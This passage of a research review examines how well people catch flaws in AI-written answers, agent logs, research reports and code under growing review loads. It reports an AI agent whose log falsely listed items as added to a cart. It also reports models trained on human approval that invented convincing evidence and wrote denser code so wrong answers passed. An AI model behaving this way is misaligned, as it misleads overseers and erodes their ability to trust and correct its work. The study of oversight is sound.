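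Blair and Maron then drew samples from the documents that the searches had not returned and mixed them into the lawyers' reading, without telling the lawyers which were which. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, the lawyers' searches had found an average of 20% of the relevant documents. The true figure was probably lower, because Blair and Maron sampled only the parts of the database where they expected to find missed documents.

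The lawyers' confidence is understandable, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they couldn't see what the searches had missed. Similarly, a contract reviewer can reread her comments and see that most are right, but she learns little from this about the flaws she missed.

Most of the misses came from differences in wording. The lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Similarly, a lawyer who checks a long contract by searching for a defined term would miss any clause where the drafter had mistakenly used a different word, which is one of the errors she is supposed to find.

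Blair and Maron argue that keyword searches find a smaller share of the relevant documents as the collection grows. In a large collection, a single word can return thousands of documents, so the searcher adds more words to narrow the results, but each added word also excludes some relevant documents. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of a given word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. On average, searching for one word finds 49% of the relevant documents, requiring two words finds 24%, and requiring five finds less than 3%.

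Earlier experiments on collections of fewer than 760 documents had produced encouraging results, which fits this argument. But Blair and Maron did not vary the size of their collection. Their explanation applies to searching rather than reading, since a person who read every page would not have to guess the right words. Reading all 350,000 pages at one minute each would take one person almost three working years.

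People can misjudge documents even when they read them. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes a 2009 evaluation of methods for finding evidence in legal documents, in which reviewers labelled documents by hand. The adjudicators who later checked disputed labels were startled by the reviewers' "flagrant errors" and warned that lawyers might be overestimating how reliable human review is.

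## Experiments on people checking AI-written answers, reports and agent work

The lawyers, journal referees and most of the programmers in these tests checked work that people had written. In a smaller group of experiments, people judge the work of AI systems. Readers usually give each answer a single verdict, correct or incorrect, so the detection rate is the share of wrong answers they reject.

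### Short, medium and long answers

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied length directly in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers that GPT-5 had written to questions from a reasoning test. Each answer had a step-by-step explanation followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. One question was whether a statement in favour of free speech depends on the assumption that free speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy.

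Eight of the answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted a flaw by changing the conclusion but not the explanation. For example, an explanation showing that an assumption was unnecessary might end with the conclusion that it was necessary. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups by length.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | 95% interval | Correct answers rejected |
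|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 13–42% | 29% |
| Medium | 54% | 36–71% | 19% |
| Long | 31% | 17–49% | 21% |

People rejected correct short answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so they apparently couldn't tell them apart. They did much better with medium-length answers and only a little better than chance with long ones.

But the intervals are wide, and the true rate could be as low as 36% for medium answers and as high as 49% for long ones. Seven wrong answers were divided among three lengths, so each length had only two or three on average, and each answer appeared at only one length. Suppose the medium group had two wrong answers, one containing a contradiction that 80% of people noticed and the other containing one that 28% noticed. The average would be 54%, and replacing the easier one with a harder one could erase the advantage of medium length. The statistical model allowed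 for differences in question difficulty, but two or three questions are too few to show how much difficulty varies.

Friedman and colleagues also point out that longer answers took longer to read. They did not measure reading time, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of length.

The planted flaws were also unusual. A reader could catch all seven by comparing the last line with the explanation, without knowing anything about the subject. Some people did, and one described "a switch at the end". An AI system's own mistake may well be in the reasoning, with a conclusion that follows from it. Such a flaw would probably be harder to catch.

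Finally, the longest answer was about a third of a page, which takes less than a minute to read. The experiment gives reason to doubt that more explanation always helps people catch errors, but it doesn't show how well they would check a 20-page report.

### Checking the record of an agent's work

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as searching several websites and then filling a shopping cart. Users can review a log of the steps afterwards, but the log may be far longer than the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and records its actions as text and screenshots.

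In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and they didn't get the right answer either.

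Participants found the logs wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. Reading the logs more carefully would not always have helped, because they were sometimes false. In one attempt to order a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed it.

In the second study, the researchers tested three kinds of summary in place of the log, which was still available in full. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements for the answer along with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist.

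But each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Participants also spent the longest on wrong answers when they had the checklist, about nine minutes compared with seven for the flowchart and five for the linked text. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may make this more likely, since it can show a sensible sequence of steps and leave out the mistake within one of them.

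The third study tested a redesigned view with 12 new people. The new view combined the checklist with the full log, and clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant line and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers in the original view and four in the new one, with about five minutes per answer. Two of the four answers in each view were wrong.

| | Original view | Redesigned view |
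|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages which imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) in each view. The small gain in accuracy therefore came from two fewer false alarms.

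With the redesigned view, people were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about those they caught. A manager who used reviewers' confidence to choose which approvals to recheck would have chosen the wrong ones. People accepted only 11 wrong answers in each view, so the size of the difference in confidence and the gain in speed are both uncertain.

The new view marked each requirement with a symbol, including a green tick for those the agent had met. The researchers suspect that the ticks raised people's confidence. They had prepared the checklists by hand but relied on the agent's log, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Such a checklist can direct a reader to the right part of a long log, but it also repeats the agent's mistakes in a form that is easier to believe.

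### What counts as overreliance

Accepting a wrong answer counts as overreliance, but it doesn't show that people trusted the answer because AI wrote it. They might have missed the same flaw in a colleague's work, just as the journal referees missed most of the flaws in papers written by people. In the experiments with programmers, labeling code as AI-written had little clear effect on how carefully people reviewed it.

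A stricter test of overreliance compares people who see the AI system's answer with people who work alone. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) cite research by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often follow wrong AI advice when they would have chosen better alone. Neither Friedman's experiment nor the agent studies included a group working without AI, so they can't show how much of the overreliance involved people who would have done better without it.

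Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about an AI system's plan could reduce overreliance. They had 214 people review the system's plan for a writing task and the draft it had produced from that plan. Apart from a short warm-up, the drafts ranged from 118 to 651 words. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Before giving their final feedback, some participants had to say what the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, and some did both. The rest only clicked a button to continue.

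People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often, although participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who had no question to answer, so it isn't clear that either question was better than none.

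The paper's adjusted analysis puts the four groups in exactly the opposite order of accuracy. It also reverses the results for the tasks, with people apparently doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones. This could be because the analysis coded correct and incorrect feedback the wrong way round. Until that is settled, the question about assumptions is at best a promising idea.

### Expert checks of long research reports

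AI systems can also search the literature and write long research reports with hundreds of factual claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialists could verify these claims. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. The students wrote research questions in their own specialities, AI systems answered with reports, and each student chose three reports to check.

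Checking everything would have taken too long, so the researchers selected about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these contained planted flaws, such as a citation to the wrong paper, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualification. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them.

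The students judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%), although they had reported high confidence. This accuracy rate covers both the 120 claims with planted flaws and the 23 sound ones. The detection rate, or the share of flawed claims they caught, must be between 53% and 73%. It is 53% (64 of 120) if they approved every sound claim, and 73% (87 of 120) if they rejected every sound claim. The 60.8% is also hard to compare with accuracy in tests where half the answers are wrong, because someone who rejected every claim here without reading it would have scored 84%.

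The students were much more accurate after seeing AI fact-checkers' verdicts, reasons and evidence. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over three rounds with successively stronger checkers.

| Before the first round of AI checking | Test claims | Student right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student and AI both right | 64 | 64 |
| Student wrong, AI right | 40 | 32 |
| Student right, AI wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Student and AI both wrong | 16 | 0 |

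The students kept their own correct verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where the AI system disagreed with it, but they never corrected a mistake that the AI system had also made. No group rechecked the claims without AI help, so part of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

Huang and colleagues report that experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims in 20 reports, or at least 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. At that rate, a report with 300 claims would take about 125 hours, more than three working weeks. The selected claims may have been harder than average, but even at five minutes each, 300 claims would take 25 hours.

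All of these figures are for specialists working in their own fields. In a pilot, people became slower and made more errors when they worked even slightly outside their speciality. For example, a specialist in training language models by trial and error had trouble with a report about models that look up documents before answering, and vice versa. A second checker from a neighbouring field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

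People in the pilot also did worse as the report went on, apparently because their attention faded after the first several claims. This comes close to showing directly that length lowers accuracy, but Huang and colleagues give no figures for the decline, or for how much time or accuracy people lost outside their speciality. Their main experiment didn't compare long reports with short ones.

### Answers trained to win approval

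Developers also use people's approval to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually with the help of a second model that predicts the ratings. If raters miss some kinds of errors, training does little to remove those errors, and the model may learn to make wrong answers look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now long out of date. In their experiments, 35 people judged answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and ten students judged short programs, with ten minutes per program. For the reading task, they trained models with two different reward systems.

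| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper describes the first and last of these changes as increases of 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

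The time limits probably raised these rates. People had three minutes to read passages that averaged nearly 4,000 words, which would take a typical reader around 15 minutes. But lack of time doesn't explain the increase after training, because people used the full three minutes both before and after it. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training and still made more mistakes.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote denser code, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. People who couldn't follow the code relied on a few simple tests, and some wrong programs passed them all.

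Later work cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages in the reading task. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was not enough to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score mainly by sounding right.

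Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and supplying the full passages. This time, as the model's scores rose, its accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human tests, the programming experiment or the training with the other reward. They agree that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that Wen and colleagues measured how strong that incentive is in practice.

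The human results still describe how people judged those particular models. Even before that training, people accepted 30 to 47% of the wrong answers, so its problems can't explain those rates.

Detection rates could also fall without any model becoming more misleading. Suppose a system's work contains 60 obvious flaws, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. The overall detection rate is 56%. If the developers then eliminate 50 of the obvious flaws, the rate drops to 32%, even though reviewers still catch each kind of flaw at the same rate and miss fewer flaws in total (34 instead of 44). Experiments that plant flaws resembling an older system's obvious mistakes would therefore overstate how well reviewers catch a newer system's flaws.

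### Why people miss rare targets

In most of these experiments, flaws were much more common than a company would tolerate. Seven of the 15 answers Friedman's participants saw were wrong, as were half of the answers in the final agent study. A good AI system might make a serious mistake in one answer in a hundred.

People who search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, miss it more often when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that, in a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists studies that found the effect among radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

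When targets are rare, people miss more of them partly because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. They also stop searching sooner, as *How one block of trials influences the next* explains. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 participants on searches in which 10% or 50% of the pictures contained a target. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

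Demanding stronger evidence before objecting can be sensible when flaws are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are flawed, she makes 500 objections, and 450 are right. If only ten are flawed, she makes 108 objections, and nine are right. Her colleagues would soon ask her to object less, even though one missed flaw might do more harm than all 99 false alarms.

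The effect is difficult to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only attempt that helped was inserting short periods with many targets and feedback on people's answers, but this also increased false alarms. Planting flaws to keep reviewers alert is a similar idea.

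Adding more people can make checking worse if they decide by majority vote. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that groups usually made fewer errors than individuals, but not in one condition where only 10% of the items were targets and individuals missed more than half of those. If three people each independently have a 60% chance of missing a flaw, a majority will miss it 65% of the time. If one objection is enough to stop a proposal, the flaw gets through only when all three miss it, which happens 22% of the time, but this rule also causes more false alarms.

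### Whether rarity matters when people read

The low-prevalence effect also occurs in tasks other than spotting objects in pictures. In *You shall not pass*, people checked for fake IDs by comparing faces, and they made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. Comparing faces is somewhat closer than spotting objects to comparing two clauses of a contract. Reading also resembles medical screening in that the material stays in view until the person decides to move on, whereas older experiments on sustained attention used signals that soon disappeared, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes.

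The likely causes could also affect readers. Someone who has approved fifty sound reports may start to skim, or decide that an odd sentence is probably fine. But a reader has to follow an argument, which may hold attention better than looking at one similar image after another. Flaws in text also vary more than weapons in bags, and a reader may notice a contradiction without looking for one.

In long proposals, flaws can be rare per page but common per document. If each page independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw, a 50-page report has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A person who reviews such reports would learn that most of them are flawed, which might keep her alert. But she would still read an average of 50 pages for each page with a flaw, and her attention might depend on that rate instead. If so, the length of the proposals would not protect her from the effect of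 rarity.

Telling reviewers to expect errors may not be enough to help them catch more. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* describes an experiment in which Lau and Huang told people, sometimes falsely, that targets would be common or rare. The error rate depended on how common targets really were, not on what people had been told. Participants may not have believed what they were told, and other research suggests that expectations do matter. A warning that AI makes mistakes could likewise have little effect if almost everything the reviewer reads is right.

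Even if the effect carries over in full, reviewers would still miss fewer flaws if AI systems were more accurate. At the miss rates that Wolfe and colleagues found, reviewers checking 1,000 items would miss 35 flaws if half the items were flawed, and three if 1% were. The number of flaws falls by a factor of 50, but the number missed falls only by a factor of about 12, because reviewers catch a smaller share when flaws are rarer.

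None of the experiments on AI-written work described here varied how often the work was wrong, and doing so with long documents would take a lot of time. If 5% of items are flawed, each participant must check 600 items to see 30 flawed ones. That takes ten hours for 100-word answers that need a minute each, but 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, for reports that need an hour each.

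## Workplaces where AI writes most of the proposals

At companies that rely on AI, reviewers face a growing queue of proposals. Nobody knows how many flaws these contain, so researchers have to use signs such as later repairs to infer what reviewers miss.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record comes from He and colleagues, who analysed 196,212 pull requests made at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave developers twelve months to double the number of pull requests merged into the main program per engineer. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and the average active developer was opening 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

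The changes also got longer. The median rose from 35 lines to 61, the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, and the share with at least 500 rose from 10% to 14%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review and, judging by average sizes, about 2.4 times as many lines. If reviewers spent no more hours on review, their time per line fell by more than half. According to the random-search formula, that would cut a detection rate of 70% to 39%. But He and colleagues could not see how long anyone spent reading, so some reviewers may have spent more time.

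The company kept up mainly by having people review a smaller share of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Silent approvals per reviewer doubled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. These results are close to what the fixed-time model predicts, in which a reviewer reports about the same number of flaws however much code arrives.

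Silent approvals rose from about 56% of the pull requests that people reviewed before the target to about 70% afterward. A 35-line change often contains nothing to object to, but a careful reviewer should find something more often in longer changes, so the share should have fallen as changes grew. The company had also begun to approve some changes automatically. If it chose easy ones, those left for people were harder than average, which makes the rise more surprising.

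The rise may also have happened because the code had fewer flaws per line, or because reviewers saw that a bot had already raised a problem and didn't repeat it. Even so, the rise is better evidence of less thorough review than the number of silent approvals alone, which would have grown with volume anyway.

The company's overall waiting times recovered because more pull requests were merged without a human comment, not because reviewing got faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first recorded change to the merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

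### Reverts and bug fixes

Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. AI-written changes were also no more likely than others to need a fix soon afterwards, once He and colleagues adjusted for how busy each change's author was. Neither measure shows the increase in missed flaws that we would expect if people were reviewing less.

The reviews that the company gave up may have been catching little that mattered. The company may have chosen low-risk changes to skip, and its review bots may have caught some of the flaws that people no longer looked for. Many of the lost comments may also have been about naming or style, since only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect.

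Alternatively, flaws may have escaped without showing up in the measures. Programmers can fix a flaw without reverting the whole change. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before they adopted AI. They opened 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the share that were bug fixes grew by more than 40%.

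Some of those fixes may have repaired old bugs that nobody had had time for. He and his colleagues could not separate old bugs from new ones because they had no access to the company's list of reported problems. They identified fixes partly by title, which inflates the count of AI-written fixes because AI tools write clearer titles than people do. But even among pull requests with recognisable titles, AI-written ones were more likely to be fixes.

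The test for follow-up fixes has a different weakness. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, its author opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes. The author also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, which suggests that these authors were busier, and the gap between the two increases could be due to chance. The test is a sensible way to check whether AI-written changes need more repairs than others, but not whether weaker review let more flaws through. Review thinned for all kinds of changes, so if flaws escaped twice as often from both AI-written and other changes, the test could still show no difference.

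Even a large drop in the detection rate could be hard to see in the number of reverts. Suppose 1,000 pull requests contain 100 flaws, and reviewers used to catch 30 of them but now catch 15. The number of missed flaws rises from 70 to 85. If one in ten missed flaws leads to a revert, the number of these reverts rises from 7 to 8.5, a difference that could go unnoticed among reverts made for other reasons.

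The same example gives some support to the idea that the lost reviews mattered little. When reviewers catch only 30% of flaws to begin with, halving that rate increases the number that escape by only about a fifth. The surge in volume has a larger effect, because 3.1 times as many pull requests would raise the number of escaped flaws from 70 to 217 at the old detection rate, and to 264 at the new one.

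The stable revert share is therefore good evidence against a collapse in quality, as He and colleagues argue, but the detection rate could still have fallen a lot. The growth in bug fixes is weak evidence that more flaws escaped review. The company was unusually well suited to adopting AI, with no limits on spending for AI tools and many new repositories, so results elsewhere could be worse.

### Comments per line in open-source AI projects

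Human comments per line have also fallen in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which mainly proposes that auditors question developers about their own work, includes counts from 224 organisations. It compares the first quarter of 2024, when its methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Between these periods, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest.

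The share of pull requests without signs of AI use that got a human review held steady at about 80%. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, but the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Multiplying the two changes suggests that the number of comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall rate, but it resembles the pattern at the company that He and colleagues studied.

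The decline was almost as steep on pull requests with no sign of AI use, so reviewers were not just paying less attention to AI-written code. But some of those pull requests may also have contained AI-written code, because the 17% with signs of AI use is only a minimum for the share that used it. If AI tools use more lines for the same job, comments per line will also fall even when reviewers are just as careful.

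Forty-two accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, apparently with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of such accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by the end, or about 40% when comparing only the same active repositories. Only 3 to 7% of these pull requests received a human comment on the code itself, compared with 20 to 26% of everyone else's. The study selected these accounts by how much they submitted, whether or not AI wrote it, so the finding is about volume.

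### Scrutiny of AI-written and human-written changes

Studies of GitHub disagree on whether AI-written changes get less scrutiny than human ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,616 pull requests by AI agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories. A person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by people.

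However, about 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Without these and other automated commands, the agents' pull requests averaged 0.43 human comments, and people's averaged 0.74. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks". Duma and colleagues had to treat pull requests without comments as unreviewed because they could not identify approvals given without a comment.

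*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Among merged pull requests that people submitted after working with an AI agent, 79% had no review or comment from anyone but the author and bots, compared with 19.8% of those that people wrote alone. But when the agent submitted the work under its own account, the figure was under 2%.

The contrast probably depends on how researchers count the person who gave the agent its task. That person's comments count as outside review if the agent opens the pull request, but their reading counts as part of writing the code if they open it themselves. In both cases, one person may have read the code once.

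In the GitHub data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, agents' work got more independent review than people's work if the person who set the task counted as independent, and less otherwise.

In the same data, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. A study that ended in 2025 could therefore report a wide gap between agents and people that has since closed.

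Some evidence suggests that AI-written code gets more attention from reviewers than human-written code. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code. But the analysis leaves out code that reviewers approved without comment, and the extra rounds may also mean that reviewers had to repeat instructions to an agent.

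The most careful comparison, by He and colleagues, was between AI-written pull requests and others by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size. After the target, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review and drew 9% more human comments. The company may have labelled AI-written pull requests inconsistently, and they may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. Still, the result agrees with the experiments in which an AI label had little clear effect. Changes at the company received less review whether or not AI wrote them, so the amount of work per reviewer seems to matter more than who wrote the change.

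### Reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewers might also relax as they get used to an AI agent. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people on GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents over seven months in 2025. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed.

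Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less closely after many good experiences. They point out that reviewers whose approvals rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. But better code would produce the same pattern, and the agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

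The study also found that approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, developers may have learned to give agents the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, which would raise approvals for agents and lower them for people even if reviewers read just as carefully as before.

The median wait for a pull request review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

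*3100 Opinions* found that people reviewed more of the agents' pull requests over time. That finding and these results could both be true if people read each pull request less closely. Testing for habituation would require planting similar flaws in the pull requests a reviewer reads early and late.

### Size, pressure and fatigue

Reviewers describe a heavier workload. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* combines interviews with 24 developers at a large company and a survey of 2,590 respondents there. The survey asked how often reviewers had certain problems and whether these had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

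| Problem | At least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

Of those asked, 56% said review left them more mentally drained than before, and 24% disagreed. One interviewee "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line". Another said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

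Fatigue could lower detection even if reviewers had enough time, since a tired person can look at a line without taking it in. The survey can't separate the effects of fatigue from those of too little time, because size, volume and pressure rose together. It also had a response rate of only 9%, and about 240 to 320 people answered each question about change. People unhappy with their review load may have been more likely to reply.

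The interviews suggest another way AI could make flaws harder to catch. Reviewers used to decide how closely to read code partly by who had written it, and they gave only a quick look to work from someone whose code usually worked. One interviewee said every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how much of it the named author wrote or checked. In terms of search theory, he has lost information about where to look and must spread the same effort more thinly.

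When many proposals are open at once, each can be correct alone and still conflict with another. One interviewee's team had several open pull requests that depended on one another, which made it impossible to know what merging any of them would do. Ten open pull requests form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so doubling the number of open requests roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

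### From lines of code to design

In the survey, 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this shift because AI tools had dealt with small problems before they started reading. Others had little choice because they could not read every line.

A reviewer who concentrates on design may be more likely to notice that a change solves the wrong problem, but less likely to notice that it gives a discount to customers above level 2 when the rule says level 2 and above. If a change contains one design flaw and nine small ones, a reviewer who always catches the design flaw and catches each small one 20% of the time will find 28% of the flaws on average. That could still be a good review if the design flaw is the most harmful one, or if automated checks catch most of the others.

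Reviewers are not sure they can rely on those checks. Among respondents who answered questions about AI review tools, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. People who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

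### Lost intent and polished code

Two common complaints about AI-written code are that nobody can explain why it is the way it is and that it looks better than it is. *3100 Opinions* sorts 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads with the help of a language model. From these it builds a theory of how AI affects review, with 67 proposed links between causes and effects.

When a person writes code, a reviewer can compare it with what the author meant to do, but an AI agent may add something that nobody asked for. For example, a change might make a program try a failed payment three times. A reviewer will see the flaw if she knows that the author wanted only one attempt. Otherwise, she sees working code and has to guess whether three attempts were intended. An interviewee in the *Level Up!* study regularly asks authors whether they meant to include such additions, and "often the answer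 is no".

A good explanation from the author would help reviewers, and the survey results on this are more positive than the interviews and blog posts. Reviewers more often encountered authors who could not explain a change, but descriptions lacked needed context less often than before. There was no clear change in how often missing reasoning prevented an effective review. AI tools can write a description for every pull request, which may help a reviewer follow what the code does, but some interviewees complained that these descriptions often leave out why the author wanted the change.

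Under the theory, tidy, conventional code makes reviewers less suspicious, so they read less closely and approve faster. According to one of its sources, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". Reviewers who distrust AI may offset this by reading more slowly and catching more flaws.

The mechanism is plausible, and in earlier experiments people accepted more wrong answers after training had made a model's answers more persuasive. But the blog and Reddit posts are opinions, some from people with products to sell, and AI may have written some of them. *3100 Opinions* presents its theory as claims for others to test. Planting the same flaw in tidy and untidy versions of the same code would test this mechanism directly.

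### Flaws that reviewers don't know they missed

Reviewers can say how tired or rushed they feel, but they cannot report flaws they never noticed. They may also misjudge their own accuracy, as did the lawyers who found far fewer of the relevant documents than they believed. In the *Level Up!* survey, 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. A separate group was asked about falling short of the thoroughness they wanted, and more of them said this had increased than said it had decreased. Neither result measures the share of flaws that reviewers caught.

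Surveys that ask reviewers how often they encounter flawed code can show a decrease even when reviewers are approving more of it. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 subtly wrong changes a month and notices ten, and a year later gets 30 and notices nine. She would truthfully report seeing slightly fewer than before, although her detection rate has fallen from 50% to 30% and the number she approves each month has risen from ten to 21.

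## Splitting a long proposal into parts

When a proposal is too long for one person to review well, a team can divide it into parts. Teams may do this more often as AI writes more of their work. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), language models typically produce larger changes, spread over more files, than people do. Splitting an 800-line change into four 200-line parts doesn't reduce the total number of lines to review, so any benefit has to come from where the team splits it and who reads each part.

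| Split by | The reviewer receives | The reviewer's task | The reviewer hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the document | Some of the pages or files | Look for any flaw in them | Comments on those pages |
| Purpose of the change | All the edits that serve one aim | Check that they achieve it | A verdict on that aim alone |
| Type of flaw | The whole document, with a checklist or a role | Look for one kind of problem | A list of problems of that kind |
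| Claim | One statement, often with its source | Decide whether it is true or supported | A verdict that someone combines with the others |

### By part of the document

Suppose a company is about to sign a 40-page contract to buy machine parts from overseas. Page 3 defines the "Delivery Date" as the day the parts leave the supplier's factory. Page 40 lets the buyer inspect the parts at its own warehouse and reject defective ones within ten days of the Delivery Date. The parts spend thirty days at sea, so the right to reject them will expire before they arrive.

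The buyer gives pages 1 to 20 to one lawyer and pages 21 to 40 to another. The lawyer with page 3 sees a clear definition of the Delivery Date. The lawyer with page 40 assumes that the Delivery Date is the day the parts arrive, and thinks ten days is reasonable. Both lawyers approve their halves, but the full contract leaves the buyer unable to reject anything.

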